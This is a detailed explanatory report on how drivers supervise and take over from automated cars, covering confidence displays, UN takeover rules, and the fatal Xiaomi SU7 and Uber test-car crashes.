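*With a Little Help From My Car* (*Human Factors*, February 2026) found that drivers in complex city traffic switched the automation off less often when the car shared what it perceived. They were also no slower to respond when they had to take over. Presumably many drivers switch the automation off because they can't tell whether the car has noticed, for example, a van pulling out ahead, and an outline around the van would show them that it has. It is less clear whether all the disengagements this prevented were unnecessary.

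Showing drivers what the car has detected may also help with silent misses, which no confidence display can reveal. The test car in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) headed for a side collision with a motorcycle in every automated drive and gave the driver no sign of trouble. If such a car outlined everything it had detected, a driver could notice that the motorcycle had no outline. In *From awareness to intent* (2026), 48 people drove a simulator through silent failures, by day and by night, with both visible and hidden hazards. Displays that showed what the system perceived and displays that showed what it planned to do both improved takeovers, mainly by improving drivers' awareness of the situation. Showing what the car perceived improved awareness more, while showing its plan did more to keep drivers' trust in line with the car's reliability.

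A missing outline is harder to notice than a visible one, though, because the driver has to see the motorcycle first, and bright outlines draw the eye to objects the car has already found.

Real detectors produce much messier pictures than simulated ones. Jansen and colleagues ran two neural networks on videos of city driving in Ulm, Germany, and showed the output, mistakes included, to 50 Americans over three days. One network coloured vehicles blue, people and cyclists red and traffic signs yellow. The other put an icon above each pedestrian predicting whether that person would cross. The most vivid complaint was about flicker, even though the researchers had removed duplicate detections to reduce it. "It changed too much on a single pedestrian", wrote one viewer, who could never be sure whether the pedestrian was going to cross. Another reported headaches. Others noticed a statue marked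 as a person and undetected people at a bus stop.

Of the 25 people who left comments, ten gave wrong overlays as a reason to trust the car less, and nine found the colours and flashing distracting or confusing. Viewers ranked the vehicle colouring first and criticised the pedestrian icons most, so they liked the display least where the network was least sure. The display worked in the sense that it showed a real weakness, but a driver can't use a prediction that changes several times a second.

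A designer can steady the display by averaging the scores over time or by requiring a larger change before an icon switches, much as trackers use two thresholds. Both methods delay updates, which hardly matters when fog thickens slowly but does matter when a child is at the kerb.

### Signals for a driver who is looking elsewhere

At Level 3 the driver may be watching a film, so a symbol in the instrument cluster is easy to miss, and checking it repeatedly takes effort. In the first experiment of Kunze's doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, 34 people used a simulator with a cartoon-like uncertainty display. Their trust matched the car's reliability better and they were more aware of the situation, but they also reported more effort because they kept glancing away from the road at the display on the dashboard.

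Kunze then tried light and a vibrating seat as signals that drivers could take in without looking. Stronger vibration, in long pulses with short breaks, worked well to signal that uncertainty had passed a set level, but vibration worked poorly to signal that uncertainty was falling again. A continuous sound would probably be worse on a long drive, because bus drivers already confused the beeps of Shield+ with those of the fare box.

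Light seems the most promising of these. In *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers' Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload* (2022), Figalová, Chuang and colleagues gave simulator drivers a light with four levels that followed the car's current reliability. The 42 participants each went through ten takeover requests. Those with the light took over more smoothly, and it didn't add to their mental workload.

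A larger experiment gives reason to doubt that a quiet signal is enough. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), 215 people watched entertaining videos on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road, while a simulated car drove itself. Some saw a bar beside the video showing the car's uncertainty. For others, the video stopped whenever the car was unsure, and a third group had both. Stopping the video made people begin to alternate between watching it and watching the road, especially when the bar had given them notice. The bar alone made their monitoring slightly worse than no uncertainty display. People absorbed in a video evidently need an interruption, and a display that interrupts them is again a warning, with a threshold and false alarms.

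Continuous feedback is still useful, because a driver who has watched the car's certainty fall for ten seconds knows why the film has stopped. In *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, Heesen and Baumann (2013) compared continuous feedback with conventional alarms and found that continuous feedback gave drivers a better understanding of the system and more appropriate trust in it.

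### Asking the driver one question

All these displays leave the driver to work out what to do, and the driver can only respond by taking the wheel or pressing a pedal. Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, instead had the driver correct the car's perception and left the driving to the car. The driver always answered the same question, whether a given pedestrian would cross.

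Eighteen licensed drivers sat in a simulator and played Tetris on a phone while the car drove through a city at up to 50 km/h. Sometimes the car approached a pedestrian whose intention it couldn't predict. By default it assumed that the person would cross, so it started braking about 50 metres away to stop 10 metres short. Six seconds before the car braked, an alarm prompted the driver to look. Some of the pedestrians were about to cross. Others stood beside a parked car, looking at a phone or facing away from the road, and in those cases the driver could prevent a needless stop by correcting the prediction.

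Each driver tried four ways of intervening. In two, the driver used the accelerator, with or without a screen showing the car's predictions. In the other two, the driver changed the prediction itself, by pressing a button on the steering wheel or touching the pedestrian on the screen.

| Method | Correct outcomes | Didn't stop for someone who wanted to cross | Stopped needlessly | Average preference (1 is best) |
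|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, no screen | 89% | 4 of 54 | 7 of 53 | 3.50 |
| Accelerator, with screen | 87% | 6 of 54 | 10 of 57 | 3.06 |
| Button, with screen | 79% | 8 of 53 | 14 of 53 | 1.61 |
| Touchscreen | 91% | 4 of 53 | 5 of 53 | 1.83 |

The touchscreen was the most accurate method, but it gave only one more correct drive than the plain accelerator, out of about 106, and the dangerous error was just as frequent. The gains in comfort were clearer. The car's speed varied least with the touchscreen, and both ways of correcting the prediction took less time and effort than holding down a pedal. Drivers liked the button best, but it had the most errors. Kuribayashi and colleagues think it split drivers' attention between the pedestrian on the screen and the control on the wheel.

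The best idea in the design is that the car brakes by default if the driver is slow or ignores the question, which delays the trip by a few seconds. The driver only has to identify false alarms, and never has to notice a person the car has missed. Drivers can still answer wrongly, and in about one case in thirteen on the touchscreen, a wrong answer meant that the car didn't stop for someone who wanted to cross. The researchers intended emergency braking to catch such errors, but left it out of the experiment.

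The six seconds of notice also have a drawback. At 50 km/h, participants get the question when the pedestrian is still about 130 metres away, and they complained that they couldn't read people's intentions at that distance and wanted to zoom in. Some also said that the outline around the pedestrian got in the way.

On a real street, the car would have to choose which pedestrians to ask about, a problem this experiment did not address. The simulator supplied the predictions, only one doubtful pedestrian appeared at a time, and participants played Tetris for at least a minute and a half before each question. Outside a school when classes let out, the same rule could produce a question every few seconds. Remote assistants who answer similar questions for driverless cars have the advantage that this is their job.

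### From a simulator to years of commuting

Simulator experiments exaggerate how often drivers need to take over. Drivers in Figalová and colleagues' study had ten takeovers in one session, so they could learn within minutes that a change in the light mattered. In ordinary driving, takeovers would be far less frequent. Nearly every low-confidence signal would pass without the driver needing to act, as most warnings on buses do, and a car owner would probably learn to ignore the light.

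Few studies last long enough for this to happen. Jansen and colleagues cite a review of 96 driver-vehicle studies, in which researchers already called two sessions "long-term". Their own viewers took six short rides in three days, and average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 on a five-point scale. The networks were as fallible on the third day as on the first, but by then the viewers had sat through several rides without an accident. The study had no comparison group without overlays, so the display may not have contributed to the rise, though it evidently didn't prevent it. Months of uneventful commuting would also raise trust.

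Drivers' irritation at a flickering display and the effort of extra glances are the findings most likely to carry over to everyday driving, because neither depends on how rare danger is. The faster and smoother takeovers are less certain to carry over. They may do so best where the car is uncertain for long, recognisable stretches, such as in heavy snow, since the driver can then check the display against the view through the windscreen.

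No production car appears to have a continuous display of its own confidence, but some give partial information. Tesla's screen shows the vehicles and pedestrians the software has detected, without confidence scores. Many cars with lane keeping show the lane markings in one colour when the camera has found them and in grey when it hasn't, a simple uncertainty display with two levels. The light bar on the steering wheel of General Motors cars with Super Cruise shows whether the system is on and whether the driver must act, but not the system's confidence.

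Kunze asks why a carmaker would draw attention to the weaknesses of its own product. One answer is that a company able to assess its system's limits would show that it understands the system better than its competitors do. Another is that governments could require such displays, as they have required measures against blind spots on lorries. UN Regulation 171 requires a car to notify the driver at a boundary it has identified, but does not require it to show how close that boundary is.

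## The ten-second rule and how long people need to take back control

Drivers who are allowed to stop watching the road need time to take back control as well as a warning. Under UN Regulation 157, a car may drive itself on motorways while the driver does something else. If the car signals the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Most people have their hands back on the wheel well before then, but they often need longer to understand the traffic around them. No such rule protects drivers who have to supervise the car throughout, and in a fatal crash in China in March 2025 the warning came two to four seconds before impact.

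### A car that drives itself on motorways

The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The original version limited cars to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted automated driving to traffic jams. The limit is now 130 km/h (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023), and governments have made further amendments since.

The car may drive itself only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. People still turn up on these roads, for example after a breakdown. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a person in plain view who walks across in front of it. At higher speeds, it only has to "implement strategies" that make a collision less likely.

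While the system is driving, the car must always be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, so its maximum permitted speed depends on what its sensors can detect in the current conditions. If fog shortens their range, the car has to slow down or hand control back to the driver.

The driver must stay available to take back control. Within every 30 seconds, the car must detect at least two separate signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. If a driver falls asleep immediately after the last sign and the car uses all the time the rules allow, it begins to stop 55 seconds later, after travelling about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h.

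### From the request to a standstill

The United Nations calls a takeover request a transition demand. Paragraph 5.4 of the regulation, together with the rules on signals and stopping, sets the sequence:

1. The car shows a light and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops at once.
2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not come to a stop unless the traffic or an obstacle requires it.
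3. After four seconds at the latest, the signal becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug of the brakes.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, ten seconds after the request at the earliest. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
5. The car stops in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or in its own lane if it can't get there. The system then switches off, and the driver can't turn it on again until the next engine start.

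The car must therefore wait at least ten seconds before it starts slowing to a stop. A driver who responds after twelve seconds can still take the wheel, but the car will already be slowing. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while stopping, so the whole sequence takes about 19 seconds and 520 metres.

### What counts as taking over

The driver can switch the system off with a button, but a single accidental touch must not be enough. The car must also make sure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off. The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, the driver only needs to take hold of the wheel and be attentive.

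To count a driver as attentive, the car only has to confirm one thing, for instance that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, or at the mirrors. A driver who grabs the wheel and looks up can therefore end automated driving two seconds after the request, having seen almost nothing of the traffic. The ten seconds keep a slow driver from losing the car's help too soon, but they don't stop a driver from taking over too quickly.

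The car may also weaken or block the driver's override if it detects that the steering or braking is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

### When the driver gets less than ten seconds

Paragraph 5.4 makes one explicit exception, for a severe failure of the automated driving system or the vehicle, such as a loss of braking or power. The car may then begin stopping immediately. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way.

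A more important limit is that the regulation treats events differently depending on whether the car knows about them in advance. If it does, as with the exit where it will leave the motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop completely before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h this means asking at least 520 metres ahead. For events it can't know about in advance, such as bad weather, road works or a load that has fallen from a lorry, the car must ask as soon as it detects them, however close they are.

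A car travelling at 130 km/h has about four seconds before it reaches an obstacle it detects 150 metres ahead. The driver still has ten seconds to take over before the minimum risk manoeuvre, so the car itself has to brake or steer to avoid the obstacle while it waits. The ten-second rule is safe only because the car remains responsible for avoiding a collision until the driver has taken over.

### The newer UN regulation

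In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved much broader rules for automated driving, which cover more than lane keeping on motorways. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system and show that their cars drive at least as well as a competent human. They must support this with simulation, track tests and road trials, record safety data in the car, and keep reporting once the cars are in use. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* quotes the motoring federation's advocacy director, who called the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

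The rules can't come into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected them to take effect in about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to the draft, which will become UN Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of them do.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tighter handover rules for the new text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car would have to stop films and games on its screens when a handover begins, strengthen its warnings if the person doesn't respond, and bring itself to a safe state if the person isn't properly engaged when the time runs out. Regulation 157 already has versions of all three requirements, so the five evidently find the new text weaker or less clear on them. They also want the car to skip the handover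 and go straight to a safe state when there is too little time for one.

### How fast people take the wheel

Much of the early research was about how short the notice could be. For *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had people in a simulator take over on a motorway five or seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. With five seconds' notice, drivers decided what to do sooner, but they drove worse, braking more and checking the mirrors less.

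Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured takeover times without time pressure in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-six people in a simulated car travelling at about 113 km/h took over whenever they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and about 6.1 seconds for those reading a magazine. Times ranged from just under 2 seconds to nearly 26. Ten seconds would have been enough for the typical driver in this experiment, but the car would have been braking to a stop before the slowest driver took over.

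The largest summary of takeover times is *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies. The studies' mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device and when the request to take over was only visual. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

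The 2.7-second average partly measures how much time researchers allowed, so it can't show how much time drivers need. Most experimenters gave drivers only a few seconds before a collision, and people who have five seconds respond within five seconds or crash. Practice within a session probably improved the results too, as it may have done in the experiments with confidence displays.

Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more when the mean was longer. For a safety rule, this variation matters more than the mean, because the rule has to work for slow drivers. It is one of the better arguments for allowing ten seconds when the average takeover takes under three.

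### How long it takes to understand the road

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex. In *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?* (2016), Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf had 79 people in a simulator take over while writing an email, reading the news, watching a video or doing nothing. The tasks made no difference to how quickly people put their hands on the wheel, but those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the middle of the lane. The deviation was small and the situations weren't critical, but the result shows that timing how quickly drivers put their hands on the wheel misses part of the effect of distraction.

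In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, people placed the cars they had seen on a map and judged whether each was faster or slower than their own. Placement improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, then levelled off, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants were watching a monitor with nothing else to do, so a driver who also has to steer may well need longer.

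Steering takes longest to settle after a driver takes back control. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) compared drivers who got control back at regular intervals with drivers who got it back because they had looked away from the road for too long. The first group steered more steadily after about ten seconds, but both groups took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

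The table compares these times with the distance a car covers at 116 km/h, the speed of the car in the Chinese crash.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 116 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First action, average of many studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 s | 87 m |
| Takeover without time pressure, while reading (Eriksson and Stanton) | 6.1 s | 197 m |
| Knowing where the other cars are (Lu and colleagues) | 7–12 s | 226–387 m |
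| Judging how fast they are moving (Lu and colleagues) | over 20 s | over 644 m |
| Steady position in the lane (Merat and colleagues) | 35–40 s | 1,130–1,290 m |

Not every takeover requires all of this. A driver who has to brake gently behind a queue needs to know little about the lane to the left, so ten seconds is a reasonable allowance. It is probably too short for a driver who has to swerve around an obstacle and needs to know whether a faster car is coming up in that lane, because people took longest to judge speed.

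The simulator study *From awareness to intent* suggested that better displays may shorten the time people need to take back control. Advance notice may shorten it too. One of the October 2026 proposals would make clear that telling people to get ready doesn't start the handover period, so a car could warn of a likely handover without reducing the time allowed for it.

### Two to four seconds at Tongling

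On the evening of 29 March 2025, three university students were travelling to an exam in a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car from the Chinese phone maker. The car was driving on an expressway at Tongling, in Anhui province, using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's Level 2 driver assistance for motorways, which can also change lanes. Xu (2025), in *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details*, reports that barriers closed the road ahead for construction and sent traffic to the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and all three died.

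Xiaomi published part of the car's log three days later. The entries below come from Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the "SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident"*.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot switched on, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alarm for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Request to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of obstacles ahead; the car begins to slow |
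| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, with the steering wheel 22 degrees to the left and the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering wheel 1 degree to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Impact with the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call |

The last speed the system could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h. News reports put the time from warning to impact at two or three seconds, but the log records the time of impact only as a range, so the interval could be anywhere from two to four seconds.

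The driver took over about a second after the warning, much faster than the average in Zhang and colleagues' studies. The last request to hold the wheel had come seven and a half minutes earlier, and it isn't known whether she was watching the road during that time. She then turned sharply and braked moderately, which looks like the reaction of someone who hadn't yet worked out the scene. Engineers quoted in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* put hard braking at about 60% of pedal pressure and said that turning so far at that speed could easily cause a skid.

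All of this rests on data that Xiaomi selected. The police investigated, but road accident reports in China usually aren't public, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which covers a different accident.

### Could anyone have stopped in time?

At 116 km/h, a car covers 64 metres in two seconds, 129 in four and 322 in ten. The SU7 covered less because it was slowing. Assuming its speed fell evenly from 116 to 97 km/h, the barrier was 59 metres away at the time of the warning if the impact came two seconds later, or 118 metres away if it came four seconds later. KrASIA estimates the distance at 60 to 130 metres.

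These distances allow a rough calculation of what other responses would have achieved, assuming a dry road, full braking at 8 metres per second squared, and no slowing before the brakes go on.

| Response to the warning | Barrier 59 m away | Barrier 118 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes fully at once | Hits at 34 km/h | Stops after 65 m |
| Driver brakes fully after 1 second | Hits at 89 km/h | Stops after 97 m |
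| Driver brakes fully after 2.3 seconds | Hits at 116 km/h | Hits at 66 km/h |

The 2.3 seconds in the last row is an average response time to an urgent alert, a figure that TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) attributes to the US road safety agency. A driver who took that long to respond would have crashed at either distance. With the barrier at 118 metres, a driver who reacted as quickly as the one in this crash could have stopped by braking as hard as possible in a straight line, which is a lot to expect of someone who has just looked up at night to see a closed lane.

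In the shorter case, the one second it took to pass control to the driver adds 55 km/h to the impact speed. The car had detected the hazard before the driver was ready to respond, yet it only began to slow and issued a warning. Its separate automatic emergency braking apparently didn't act. TechNode reports that Xiaomi's system brakes for vehicles but not for cones, barriers or guardrails, partly to avoid false braking. The compromise between misses and false alarms that bus drivers complained about thus removed the only response that could have worked at the shorter distance.

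### How far ahead the car can see

To warn the driver ten seconds before impact at 116 km/h, the car would have had to recognise the barrier from 322 metres away. The standard SU7 has cameras, one radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. An industry insider told KrASIA that camera systems of this type detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway and become much less reliable beyond 60 metres. At that speed, the car covers 100 metres in 3.1 seconds and 60 metres in 1.9 seconds. The warning at Tongling therefore came at roughly the point when such a system could be expected to give one.

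A car that can detect obstacles 100 metres ahead would have to drive no faster than 36 km/h to guarantee ten seconds' notice. Even a sensor with a reliable range of 250 metres would give less than eight seconds at 116 km/h. No realistic sensor can give ten seconds' warning of an unexpected obstacle at motorway speed, so the warning has to come from another source, such as a map that shows road works, or the car has to deal with the obstacle itself.

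Regulation 157 takes the second route. A car driving itself at 116 km/h must be able to stop for a blocked lane. It travels 16 metres in the half-second the computer takes to respond, then another 104 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, the level above which the regulation treats braking as an emergency manoeuvre. A car with the detection range that KrASIA's insider describes couldn't drive itself at that speed under the UN rules. It could use the same system as driver assistance, because the law relied on the driver to see what the cameras missed. Late alerts are also at issue in Tesla crashes.

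### What China changed

The crash prompted Chinese regulators to draft stricter rules for driver assistance, which they were finalising by July 2025, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025) reports that in September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars because their motorway assistance might not properly recognise or respond to extreme situations. The remedy was an over-the-air software update.

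The main rule is GB 47955-2026, a mandatory national standard for driver assistance. In April 2026 the industry ministry gave the public one week to comment on a draft. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the draft emphasises that drivers must stay engaged and includes measures against misuse. The ministry announced the final version on 2 July. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that keep a single lane, change lanes or follow a route, with requirements on how they work, the data they record and the training of users. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) puts the share of new Chinese passenger cars with such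 systems at 70%, and more than 30% have route-following systems like the one in the SU7.

China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving, GB 44721-2026, will also take effect on 1 July 2027, TechNode reports. The voluntary 2024 standard it replaces is probably the source of the ten seconds that commentators held against Xiaomi, since TechNode mentions Chinese guidelines from September 2024 under which a car should allow at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover. If so, the guideline was written for cars that can keep driving while they wait for the driver, which the SU7 could not do.

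A stricter standard for driver assistance can make it harder to go seven and a half minutes without supervising, but it can't extend the range of cameras to 322 metres. Rules on engagement can be expected to help by keeping drivers watching the road. If the driver at Tongling had been watching, she might have noticed signs, cones or brake lights well before the car detected them. Manufacturers could also make automatic braking respond to barriers, though this would cause some needless stops.

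### Who is driving?

A driver who takes over in time can still misjudge what the car is now doing, a mistake human factors researchers call mode confusion. Sarter and Woods (1995) described it among airline pilots in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* By then, cockpit automation had gained many settings that looked alike but behaved differently. One likely explanation for the 1992 crash of an Airbus near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people, is that the crew entered a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was set to treat the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

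Cars have fewer settings, but the drivers have far less training. A confused driver may think the car is still steering after it has stopped, or may fight a system that is still on. A driver may also know that the system is on but misunderstand what it is responsible for. KrASIA cites the Tongling driver's mother, who said she had warned her daughter not to rely on the car and that her daughter had answered that the technology was proven.

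Under Regulation 157, a car may not switch itself to ordinary driver assistance when automated driving ends. If it did, a driver who had just taken over would feel the car holding its lane and could reasonably conclude that it was still driving. The car may, however, provide steering help that gradually fades, which makes sense given how long drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed to settle. Automatic emergency braking stays on. While the car drives itself, it must show a steering wheel or car symbol marked "A" or "AUTO", or a standard symbol, along with a second signal that the driver can notice without looking directly at it. The second signal must change when the car asks the driver to take over.

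A driver who brakes hard without holding the wheel slows the car and may believe that this has ended automated driving, as it would end cruise control. Under Regulation 157, the system stays on, issues a takeover request and keeps steering until the driver takes hold of the wheel. This prevents the car from being left unsteered, but the driver has to understand the request to know why the car is warning them.

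The Tongling log leaves a similar question about the second after the warning. The car had begun to brake by itself before the driver took over and pressed the brake pedal to 31%. She may have expected the car to keep braking as well, or she may have been startled. Nothing Xiaomi published shows which.

One of the October 2026 proposals for the new UN regulation would replace the sudden switch with a gradual one. The car would reduce its control as the person took over, and could increase it again if the car began to move unsafely. This would fit what the experiments found about steering, but it would also create a period in which the person and the car are both driving, when a driver is most likely to be wrong about who is in charge. The same countries want the car to tell the person promptly if it calls off a handover, and why. Without that message, a driver with both hands on the wheel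 might not know that the car had taken back control.

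## The fatal Uber test-car collision in Tempe, 2018

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 63 km/h hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any pedestrian crossing. She was the first person to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the car warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, compared with two to four seconds at Tongling.

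The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with lidar, radars, cameras, and software that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but the software was still in development, so an operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and correct mistakes, which in practice is the job of a Level 2 driver.

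### Six seconds of changing labels

The car's log shows how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
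| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its category. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex, explains that the software discarded the earlier positions whenever the category changed. An object newly classified as "other" therefore had neither earlier positions nor a goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crossing also had no goal, because Uber's engineers hadn't provided for people crossing there. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only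 while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The positions in the final report show that the software could have predicted the conflict almost four seconds before impact if it had kept two of Herzberg's positions. She was about 3 metres into the road 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 6 metres in at 3.9 seconds, when she was entering the left of the two through lanes. That is a brisk walk of 1.8 metres per second. Continuing in a straight line at that speed would have taken her into the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when she entered it.

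The sensors detected Herzberg and the tracker followed her until the crash, so this was not a silent miss, in which a system outputs no box or score. The system repeatedly changed its classification of her, which was a clear sign of uncertainty that the car could have reported to the operator.

### Action suppression

At 1.2 seconds the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than 5 metres per second cubed. It then began what Uber called action suppression:

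1. For one second the car held back its planned braking, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over.
2. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the speed of the impact.

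Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. But the rule worked badly when the hazard was real. If stopping before a stationary obstacle requires braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, it requires even harder braking a second later, when the car is 19 metres closer. The car could brake hard after the delay only if the danger had decreased in the meantime, for instance because the person had stepped out of the way.

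The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered at least as much as the delay. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 70 km/h. If Uber had removed only the delay, the impact speed would have been roughly 56 km/h instead of 63. If it had also used the build-up limit it adopted later, which is four times as high, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

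An alert announcing the slowdown sounded only when suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car also had alerts for leaving the mapped area and for faults in the sensors or the data recording, but the sensors were working normally that night. Uber had no alert for an object that the software kept reclassifying. The repeated reclassification of Herzberg triggered no other response either, because until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane.

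### The braking system Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

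Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

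### What the operator was doing

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She last looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

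She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators reported problems, but its log shows no input near the time of the crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

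Researchers distinguish vigilance decrement, in which people supervising a machine notice fewer rare events the longer they watch, from automation complacency, in which they check the machine less because it has nearly always worked. The NTSB blames complacency and cites research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, including the finding that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

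Complacency also fits the timing better. Vasquez's programme was playing before the car reached a public road, so a long, dull period of monitoring can't explain why she started it. She had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode. On the first loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch where the crash later happened, and nothing had gone wrong.

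Vasquez also clearly broke the rules, but so did other operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers found 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because managers rarely looked at the videos and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. No one had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos. She had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

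### From two people to one

When Vasquez joined in June 2017, each car carried two people, one at the wheel and one noting unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let it run more test cars. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

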